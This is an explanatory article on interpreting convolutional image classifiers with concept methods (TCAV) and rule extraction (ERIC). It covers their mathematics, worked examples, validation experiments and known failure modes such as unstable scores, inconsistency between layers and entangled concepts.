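# Explaining convolutional networks with concepts and extracted rules: TCAV, ERIC and their limits

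## What does it mean to explain an image classifier with concepts or rules?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier made of many layers of small learned pattern detectors. The network slides these detectors across a photograph, combines their responses and produces a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "street". The class with the highest score is the prediction, which comes without an explanation. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every multiplication behind the score, but these involve millions of learned numbers, none of which is labelled with a meaning.

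Researchers have tried since the late 1980s to restate what neural networks compute in terms people can follow. Two kinds of method try to do this for CNNs. Concept methods start from a human idea, such as "striped", and measure how strongly a class depends on it. Rule-extraction methods replace part of the network with if-then rules that a person can read and also apply to new images. Both simplify the network, and what they leave out is hard to see without knowing roughly what happens inside it.

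### From image to class score

VGG16 is a convenient network to follow because its layout is regular and because Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) used it for rule extraction in *ERIC*. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, where they compared networks of increasing depth. The 16 in its name is the number of layers with learned weights, 13 convolutional followed by 3 dense.

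The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A kernel, also called a filter, is a small block of learned weights. In the first layer it covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network multiplies the numbers in the window by the matching weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Then it moves the window by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid is the kernel's activation map. Its values are high where the image matches the kernel's pattern and zero where the match is poor.

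The first layer has 64 kernels and therefore produces 64 activation maps. Kernels in the second layer slide across all 64 maps at once, so they respond to combinations of the patterns detected by the first layer, and each later layer combines the patterns from the layer before it. Deeper kernels also respond to larger areas of the image. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 kernels cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and three cover 7 by 7. At five points the network applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block of a map and so halves its height and width. The maps shrink from 224 cells a side to 7, while the number of kernels per layer grows from 64 to 512 in the six deepest convolutional layers (8 to 13).

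The last pooling step outputs 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells, or 25,088 numbers. Each of the 4,096 units in the first dense layer computes a weighted sum of all these numbers. A second dense layer of the same width follows, and a third produces one score per class. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Explanation methods often use the raw score instead, because a fall in other classes' scores can by itself raise a class's probability. The network has 138 million weights, about three quarters of them in the first dense layer.

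An early method, the saliency map, shows how much the class score would change with a tiny change in each pixel (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013). The map is bright where the score is most sensitive. It locates these areas in one photograph but doesn't identify the concept behind them. For example, a bright patch on a zebra's flank could reflect the stripes, the contrast or the outline of the animal. The map also doesn't show whether two bright patches counted jointly or separately. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) notes this limitation for most methods that score the importance of input features.

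### A concept and a rule, side by side

"Stripes matter to zebra" is a different type of explanation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method behind it, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user supplies example pictures of striped things, and the method estimates whether pushing the network's internal activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The result is one number for the class, the share of zebra photographs for which the push raises the score.

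Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 to distinguish desert roads, forest roads and streets, then extracted rules from it, including LW ∧ ¬SG → street. LW and SG are arbitrary names for two kernels in the last convolutional layer, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each condition, called a literal, is either a symbol (the kernel is active) or its negation (the kernel is not active). The researchers named LW "crowd" and SG "grass" after looking at the training images that activated each kernel most strongly. Under this rule, an image is classified as a street if the "crowd" kernel is active and the "grass" kernel is not.

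With TCAV, a person chooses a concept and then looks for it in the network, so the method cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. ERIC starts with the kernels, and a person then has to find words for them and may not find good ones. TCAV represents "striped" as a direction across the activations of a whole layer, while ERIC links "crowd" to a single kernel. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) organises its survey of concept explanations around this difference between layers and single kernels.

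A TCAV score also cannot be used to classify images, because knowing that stripes matter to the zebra class is not enough to sort photographs into zebras and horses. A full list of rules, called a rule-set, can do this, and its rules can express combinations and absences, such as "no grass". However, ERIC has to binarise each kernel's graded response to active or inactive before any rule can apply, so a kernel just over its threshold becomes indistinguishable from one far above it.

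An extracted rule is a claim about the network, so it can explain the network well even if it is inaccurate about the world. This rule is a bad description of streets, since many have grass and crowds also gather in fields. But Townsend and colleagues point out that people and no grass are enough to identify a street for a network that has only had to choose between deserts, forests and streets.

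### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation, such as a saliency map, covers the prediction for a single image, while a global one covers the network's behaviour across a whole class or all images. TCAV scores and ERIC's rule-sets are both global. So are 78 of the 81 distinct rule-extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed. However, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, judge that rules for one input and its neighbourhood follow a network more faithfully than rules that must hold for every possible input.

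Post hoc methods explain a network after it has been trained and leave it unchanged. Other networks are designed to be explainable from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, one layer contains a unit for each of a set of named concepts, such as wing colour, and the network has to base its final prediction on that layer. Training the model requires images labelled with concepts as well as classes, which Lee and colleagues count among the main limitations of the approach. The approach also offers little to someone who already has a network that works well, which was part of Kim and colleagues' case for post hoc methods. Townsend and colleagues add that training under such constraints may make the network less able to find patterns that people did not already know about.

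TCAV and ERIC are both post hoc, meaning they are applied to a network after it has been trained. This makes them widely usable, but the explanation is separate from the network and can fail to match how the network classifies images.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts rule-extraction methods by how they use the network's interior, which is an older and finer division.

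Pedagogical extraction feeds inputs to a network, records the outputs and learns rules that reproduce the pairing. It doesn't use the network's internals, so it works with any classifier. TREPAN, a program Craven and Shavlik developed in the 1990s, queries a network in this way to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom is a rule. The method is less useful for images because the inputs are pixels, and a rule about the brightness of a single pixel might be correct without helping anyone understand the classification.

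Decompositional extraction, in its classic form, finds rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then merges them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. To find the rules for one unit, many of these methods search for combinations of inputs that are enough to activate it, and a unit with n yes-or-no inputs may have 2ⁿ combinations to check. With shortcuts, this search was feasible for the small networks of the time, but a unit in the first dense layer of VGG16 has 25,088 inputs. ERIC keeps the search much smaller by treating a whole kernel as one symbol, however many cells its activation map has.

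Eclectic extraction combines the decompositional and pedagogical approaches. Andrews and colleagues reserved the term for techniques that use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to assist a rule-learning algorithm. Later authors use it slightly differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, for example, apply it to methods that examine the internal units but produce rules directly from inputs to outputs. Borderline cases are common, and ERIC is one. The ERIC paper describes the method as mostly decompositional but partly pedagogical, because it writes rules only for the deeper part of the network and treats the rest as a black box. TCAV falls outside the scheme because it extracts no rules, though it does need access to the network's internal activations.

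Black-box, or pedagogical, methods have remained popular. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) classified 132 extraction methods and found that nearly half were pedagogical.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

A rule-set makes its own predictions, so one can compare them with the network's predictions and with the true labels. Fidelity is the share of images on which the rules predict the same class as the network, whether or not that class is right. Accuracy is the share of images on which the predicted class matches the true label, and it can be measured for both the network and the rules.

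Suppose a network sorts ten photographs into two classes, forest road and street, and gets nine right. Rules extracted from the network give the same answer as it does on eight of the ten, so their fidelity is 80%. Their accuracy depends on which two photographs they disagree on. Because there are only two classes, the rules are right whenever they contradict a wrong answer. They are therefore 90% accurate if one disagreement is on the photograph the network got wrong, and 70% accurate if both are on photographs it got right.

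| | One disagreement falls on the network's error | Neither disagreement does |
|---|---|---|
| Network right, rules agree | 8 images | 7 images |
| Network right, rules disagree | 1 image | 2 images |
| Network wrong, rules agree | 0 images | 1 image |
| Network wrong, rules disagree | 1 image | 0 images |
| Fidelity | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 90% | 70% |

With two classes, the accuracy of the rules is a − d + 2e, where a is the network's accuracy, d is the share of images on which the rules and the network disagree, and e is the share of all images on which the rules correct a network error. In the example, this gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 when one of the two disagreements corrects an error, and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when neither does. With three or more classes, disagreeing with a network error no longer guarantees a correct prediction, because the rules can choose another wrong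 class.

In the 90% case, the rules are exactly as accurate as the network but disagree with it on one image in five. A report that gave only accuracies would make them look like a perfect substitute. Rules with 100% fidelity would also reproduce the network's mistakes, which is desirable in an explanation but may not be in a classifier. Ras and colleagues call fidelity arguably the most important property an explanation can have, but fidelity only measures whether the answers match, and two procedures can give the same answer for different reasons.

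Readability is harder to measure, so researchers usually measure length instead. Here, the size of a rule-set is the total number of conditions in all its rules. Townsend and colleagues use this measure because, they argue, a longer program takes longer to read and understand. Suppose the rule-set for the ten photographs has two rules: "crowd and no grass, so street" and "tree tops, no wall and no crowd, so forest road". Its size is 2 + 3 = 5. Other researchers count the rules or take the average number of conditions per rule. None of these measures depends on whether a name such as "crowd" describes its kernel well.

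Extra conditions let the rules separate images that a shorter list would group together, so fidelity tends to rise as the list gets longer and harder to understand. But if two images activate exactly the same kernels after binarisation and the network puts them in different classes, no rule over those kernels can match the network on both. How much fidelity to give up for a shorter list depends on the use. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a doctor who must justify a decision to others needs the readable version, while a fully automated task with no such accountability can favour accuracy.

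### A short chronology

The first method for extracting rules from a neural network dates from 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, and by 1995 there were enough for Andrews and colleagues to classify. The field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had faded, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest. It picked up again once deep networks made interpretability a pressing subject. Kim and colleagues first posted TCAV in November 2017 and published it in 2018. ERIC followed in October 2020. NeSyFOLD, a neuro-symbolic method (one that joins a neural network to logical rules), appeared in papers from 2023 to 2024. Like ERIC, it builds its rules on binarised kernels, but it names the kernels automatically.

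## How does TCAV test whether a concept matters to a class?

TCAV needs a trained network, images of one class, and two other sets of images, one showing the concept and one chosen at random. It uses these two sets to find a direction in a layer's activations, then uses the class images to test the effect of a very small step in that direction.

### From pictures to a direction

To test whether the concept "striped" matters to the class "zebra", the user first collects pictures of striped things. These can come from anywhere, and "striped" does not have to be one of the network's classes. A few dozen pictures can be enough. Been Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in one experiment, and Kim suggested 20 as an example in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). She also pointed out that the concept has to be something a picture can show,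 so "love" would be difficult.

The user then runs both sets of pictures through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. If the layer is convolutional, the user joins each picture's activation maps into a single list, whose length is the maps' width times their height times the number of kernels. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per activation, so the last pooling step of VGG16 gives a space of 25,088 dimensions.

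Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones in this space. It has a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b. A picture with activations a falls on the striped side of the boundary if w · a + b is above zero, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The original code uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). Logistic regression is a common alternative, and some later versions skip the classifier and subtract the average activations of the random pictures from the average for the concept pictures.

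The vector w is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Dividing it by its own length gives a vector of length one, which is the concept activation vector:

v = w / ‖w‖

The boundary is rarely perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%. Accuracy is still useful evidence about the layer, because a classifier can only separate the pictures if the layer's activations carry some information that differs between them. Kim and colleagues compared accuracy on held-out pictures at different layers. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers, as one would expect if later layers combine simple patterns into complex ones.

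But a network can encode a concept without using it for a particular class. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding from use. The classifier's accuracy shows whether the layer encodes the concept, and a second calculation shows whether the class score depends on it.

### From a direction to a score

Let f(x) be the activations of image x at the chosen layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the raw score for "zebra". TCAV calculates how quickly this score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

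S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h has one entry per activation, which gives the rate at which the zebra score rises as that activation increases. Its dot product with the CAV is the directional derivative S. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative for each pixel separately, while S is a single number for a direction that may involve thousands of activations.

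The user repeats this for every image of the class and counts how often S is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the layer has only two activations and the classifier has learned the weights (3, 4). The weight vector has length 5, and dividing by it gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The class has five images, each with its own gradient because the layers between the chosen one and the output are nonlinear.

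| Image | Gradient | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | S | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 | No |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 | −0.4 | No |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. For image 1, a step of length 0.01 along the CAV adds 0.006 to the first activation and 0.008 to the second, which raises the class score by about 0.014.

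Schnoor and colleagues describe the score as an average of yes-or-no votes, one per image. The size of each derivative has no effect, so if S for image 1 were 14 instead of 1.4, the score would still be 0.6. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could take size into account, but a share is easy to interpret. As Wenkmann and Garreau explain, a score near 1 means that the concept pushes the network towards the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes the network away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. A score of 0.6 therefore means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the network's output for the class by an unknown amount for 60% of the images, not that stripes account for 60% of the decision.

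### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier will find a boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. A CAV from two random sets has no meaning, but it still produces a TCAV score, which can be high by chance.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random pictures each time. Each run gives a slightly different CAV and its own TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. The test statistic is

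t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. The test is two-sided because a concept can count against a class as well as for it. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a conventional threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

The test removed misleading results. In one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

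With 500 runs, a concept can pass the test even if its effect is tiny. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 500 runs, t is about 3.4 and the concept passes easily, but over 10 runs with the same average and spread, t is about 0.5 and it fails. A pass shows that the average score is reliably different from 0.5, but the user still has to check by how much. The test also varies only the random pictures, so it cannot show whether another set of striped pictures would have given a different result.

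Later users have changed the details. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and require a p-value below 0.01. They compare the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets instead of assuming that a meaningless CAV would average exactly 0.5, though they have found that it usually comes close. Rahman, Islam and colleagues also compared against random CAVs when they applied TCAV to skin-cancer classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026).

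### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Pictures of brown hair and of black hair differ from random pictures mainly in that they show hair, so the two CAVs will point in much the same direction and the two scores will mostly measure the effect of hair, not its colour.

A relative CAV deals with this by replacing the random pictures with pictures of the other concept. The classifier learns to separate brown hair from black hair, so features they share no longer help. With more than two concepts, the user compares each one with all the others pooled. To test "striped", for example, Kim and colleagues compared striped pictures with a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Many of their experiments use relative CAVs.

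With two concepts, the relative CAV for one is the exact reverse of the CAV for the other, so every derivative changes sign. In the worked example, the reversed CAV is (−0.6, −0.8) and its score is 0.4. The two scores add up to 1 unless some derivatives are exactly zero. A low relative score for "dotted" could therefore mean either that dots count against zebras or that dots help a little and stripes help much more.

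### Checking a score without predictions

TCAV produces one number for each combination of concept, class and layer, so testing three textures on one class at nine layers gives 27 numbers. Each number is calculated from a derivative that measures how a class score would change, rather than how high it is. Neither the numbers nor the derivative predicts the class of an image.

This means TCAV has no fidelity in the sense used for rules, so Kim and colleagues had to look for other evidence that its scores were right.

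The TCAV paper first checked the CAVs themselves by sorting pictures not used to train a CAV according to how closely their activations pointed in its direction. When pictures of stripes were sorted by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the pictures of chief executives showed suits and ties. When pictures of neckties were sorted by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing them. The paper also generated images that activated a CAV as strongly as possible, and the results for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" resembled those concepts. These checks suggest that the CAVs capture something related to their names, though a person has to judge the resemblance. The "CEO" result also shows how easily a CAV can pick up whatever else its example pictures have in common.

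A stronger check requires knowing in advance what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues created such a case using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how reliable the captions were. In the cleanest version, every cab had the caption "cab". In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption with a fixed probability, for example 30%. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

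To find out whether each network relied on the object or the caption, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the object, and if accuracy fell, it had depended on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for the object concept, defined by photographs of the class, and the caption concept, defined by pictures with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

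For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high TCAV scores for the object. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the object. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on caption-free photographs and the TCAV score for the object rose together. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score follows what a network uses. Kim and colleagues also showed human raters saliency maps for two of these networks, and the raters could rarely tell whether the caption or the object mattered more.

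The accuracy test is only an approximate ground truth, as the TCAV paper acknowledges. It shows that a network can classify images without the caption, but a network that had learned to use both the image and the caption might still use the caption when it is present. The experiment was also small, with results for two classes in four networks, and the agreement between TCAV scores and accuracy rests on comparing two sets of curves.

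*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) noted that the earlier experiment gave no quantitative measure for comparing explanation methods, and introduced a larger test that does. Yang and Kim made 100,000 images by pasting objects from 10 classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of 10 kinds of scene. They trained one network to identify the object and another to identify the scene. Removing the objects cut the first network's accuracy from 91% to about 10%, which is chance level, but did not reduce the second's. An explanation method should therefore rate objects as much more important to the first network than to the second. The method's score is the difference between the two ratings, so the test doesn't require knowing exactly how important an object is to either network. Yang and Kim tested TCAV and six methods that score pixels,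 and found that the ranking of methods depended on the measure used.

### Stripes, dumbbells and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, without knowing the right answers in advance. Many results were unsurprising. "Red" mattered to fire engines, "striped" to zebras and "Siberian husky" to dogsleds.

The zebra result is easy to reproduce. *TCAV Image*, a worked example in Captum, a library of explanation tools, tests GoogLeNet with 120 striped pictures and 50 zebra photographs. At three layers and with two different random sets, the score for "striped" is either 1 or 0.98, so the derivative is positive for at least 49 of the 50 zebras. The example differs slightly from the original method because it averages gradients over several points instead of taking one gradient per image.

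Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, used a network to generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures kept including a muscular arm. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to test whether arms mattered to the dumbbell class. They collected only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" was more important to the class than the other concepts they tested. The generated pictures had already shown that a network can associate arms with dumbbells, and TCAV added a number that can be compared across concepts.

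Kim and colleagues also tested concepts of gender and race, which were not among the labels used to train either network. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They compared several race concepts for the class "ping-pong ball", and the scores supported an observation by Stock and Cissé in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017). That paper reported that a network very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls. The race signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output, while texture already influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

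A method like TCAV seems most useful for findings such as these, because a user can test for a bias that nobody labelled in the training data. In the interview, Kim gave the example of a doctor who suspects that a bluish tint in the images is driving predictions of cancer. A high score for "blue" would be a warning. However, a user cannot tell from the scores which part of the example pictures is responsible. Stock and Cissé's observation involved both race and red clothing, and a CAV trained on photographs of people may reflect clothes, backgrounds or anything else that differs between the groups.

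In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues altered images so that a network would misclassify them as zebras. One was essentially random noise, and another was an ordinary photograph of something else with changes too small to see. The network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence, but their patterns of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebra images. Kim and colleagues suggest that an unusual pattern could flag such attacks, but acknowledge that this may not be enough to build a defence on.

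### A model for eye disease

The last experiment used a medical network and involved a doctor who could judge the results. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for signs in photographs of the eye. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had trained a CNN on more than 1.6 million such photographs to predict the grade (*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, 2017). Kim and colleagues used the signs as concepts.

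For grade 4, the scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for one with no diagnostic value. For grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also for another sign, HMA, which is more typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2), and Kim and colleagues saw the HMA score as consistent with this error. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

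This is a good example of how an expert might use TCAV, but the score explains the error less directly than it seems to. A high HMA score for grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the output for grade 1. The network over-predicts when its output for grade 2 is higher than its output for grade 1, and the grade 1 score alone doesn't show that HMA causes this. The result is consistent with a network that treats HMA as evidence for both grades and so separates them poorly, but supporting that reading would require the HMA score for grade 2.

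Another possible cause is the way the system turns probabilities into grades. Krause and colleagues found that when their network differed from the specialists by two or more grades, its grade was too high in 53 of 56 cases. They attribute this to the thresholds for assigning grades, which they deliberately set low so that screening would miss few patients. The system checks grades from most to least severe and assigns the first one whose probability passes its threshold, so a mild case can come out as moderate even if the network gives "mild" a higher probability. TCAV measures the class score before any threshold applies, so it could not detect an error that the thresholds introduce.

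## When does a TCAV score mislead?

A concept can pass the significance test and still mislead the user about the network. The score may depend on which random images the user sampled or which layer they chose. The CAV may represent something other than the concept it is named after. A concept that appears alongside a class in photographs may have no effect on the network's output. These failures have different causes, so fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

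### Scores that flip

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their size, so when the derivatives are close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can change the score completely.

A TCAV score misleads most clearly when the layer feeds the class score linearly, because every image then has the same gradient. Suppose the gradient is (1, −0.7) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. If retraining with new random pictures turns the CAV by about 3.5 degrees, to (0.55, 0.835), the derivative becomes 0.55 − 0.5845 = −0.0345 and the TCAV score drops to 0. A small step along either CAV hardly changes the class score, but a reader would conclude from the first TCAV score that the concept always helps the class, and from the second that it always hurts.

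Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers for this reason. In other layers, the gradient varies between images, so only derivatives near zero are likely to change sign.

Using more random pictures makes the CAV more stable, but not always the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and their experiments on images, tables and text matched this result. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline images, whose derivatives are so close to zero that they can change sign however precise the CAV becomes. They recommend dividing a fixed supply of random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

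Schnoor and colleagues disagree with splitting the supply. Their alternative, α-TCAV (May 2026), uses all the pictures for one CAV and replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

vote = Φ(αS)

Here S is the directional derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α gives the original TCAV vote, and an α near zero gives every image a vote of about 0.5.

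In the model used to justify smoothing, S for one image is normally distributed across repeated draws of the pictures, with mean μ, the concept's true effect, and standard deviation σ/√N. The probability of a positive vote in ordinary TCAV is then Φ(√N μ/σ). For a neutral concept, μ is zero, so this probability is 1/2 and the vote's variance is 1/4 for any N, the highest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

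The formula also implies that, with enough pictures, a negligible effect produces the same vote as a large one. If μ is only 0.05σ, the chance of a positive vote is 62% with 40 pictures, 84% with 400 and 99.9% with 4,000. Splitting the pictures among runs reduces the variance, but each run has fewer pictures, which pulls the average towards 0.5.

To score a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each image's S by its standard deviation τ, multiply by a constant κ, apply Φ and average over the images. They recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, each image contributes the probability that the concept's true effect on it is positive, assuming no prior expectation either way. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s separate runs and no more variance. This guarantee assumes normally distributed CAVs with known variability, which in practice the user has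 to estimate.

In the two-activation example, suppose τ is 0.05 and the alternative is to average five runs:

| Method | Score at S = 0.04 | Score at S = −0.0345 | Variance for a neutral concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one run | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary TCAV, average of five runs | Depends on all five CAVs | Depends on all five CAVs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.032 |

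Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on ten species and ten visible attributes from a collection of bird photographs. In each setting, they drew 250 samples of 40, 160 or 400 pictures. Ordinary TCAV varied most in every setting. The version matched to five runs varied least and had about the same error as averaging five runs.

Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so its main benefit is that it represents uncertainty more accurately. A score of 0.99 at κ = 1 still means only that the effect is almost certainly positive, and it may be very small. Smoothing also doesn't help if the CAV points in the wrong direction. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV can pick up the species along with the attribute. Reference CAVs that balanced the species sometimes gave considerably different scores from ordinary CAVs.

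### Layers, positions and neighbouring concepts

Nicolson and colleagues studied three properties of CAVs that can make a precise TCAV score misleading. They needed to know which concepts a network should use to recognise each class, so they created Elements, a set of artificial images. Each image contains four objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". They also tested a ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet photographs.

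Users often compute a score at one layer and treat it as a fact about the network. For this to be safe, CAVs for the same concept at different layers should have the same effect. Let f turn the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

This consistency fails when the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 2 to an activation of 5 raises the output by 2, adding 2 to −1 raises it by 1, and adding 2 to −4 has no effect. No single v₂ can match all three. Nicolson and colleagues proved that, for a smooth f, consistency requires f to be the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with every step of v₁, which a trained network is unlikely to contain. In ResNet-50, they found a smaller mismatch for "striped" than for random directions, but even optimising v₂ to reduce the mismatch did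 not eliminate it.

TCAV scores for the same concept and class can conflict between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the CAV classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for the tiger and leopard classes at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

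To find out how common this is, the researchers used a consistency measure. It is 1 if the scores at all layers fall on the same side of the average for random CAVs, and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet (6 classes, 16 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Layers split evenly | 5.5% of cases | 2.1% of cases |
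| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% of cases | 14% of cases |

Most concepts therefore get similar results at most layers, but a user who tests only one layer cannot know whether the concept is an exception. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. This reveals any conflicting results but doesn't resolve them, since each layer may represent a different aspect of the concept.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. If the striped example pictures all have their stripes on the left, the CAV will tend to have its largest weights on the left side of the activation maps, and it will mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues recommend mapping the length of the CAV's weight vector at each cell, which makes a lopsided CAV easy to spot. They also made position-specific CAVs deliberately to test a network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for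 stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while the scores of those for the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. This showed that the network had learned to take position into account.

The third property, entanglement, is harder to deal with. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if pictures containing the second lie further along the CAV than pictures without it. The researchers trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. They compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two CAVs showed no positive association in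 the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Even the small association affected the scores. For "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in the first version, but "red" also scored high in the second. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably did not use colour. Perfect accuracy shows that it did not need red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence, since red guaranteed a triangle. Either way, the score for "red" could not separate the effects of colour and shape.

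One suggestion is to check how similar the CAVs are to each other before interpreting any scores, and a medical example shows why. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, was tested for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The CAV classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random pictures, and 60 to 75% accurate when it was pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature.

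Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, a problem that checking only whether the results made medical sense would have missed. Most scores agreed across layers, and irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. But with the second comparison set, the CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This is probably because the opposites shared a comparison set, so both CAVs partly represented "not one of those pictures".

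### Correlation taken for cause

Entanglement is one way that a correlation in the data can be mistaken for an influence on the network. Suppose most training photographs of bicycles also show cars. A network may still learn to recognise the bicycle alone, and editing out the cars would then not change its output.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose measuring the result of that edit. For a network output f and a concept C, the causal concept effect is

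CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

E is an average over images, and "do" means setting the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain cars with images that do not, and these may differ in many other ways.

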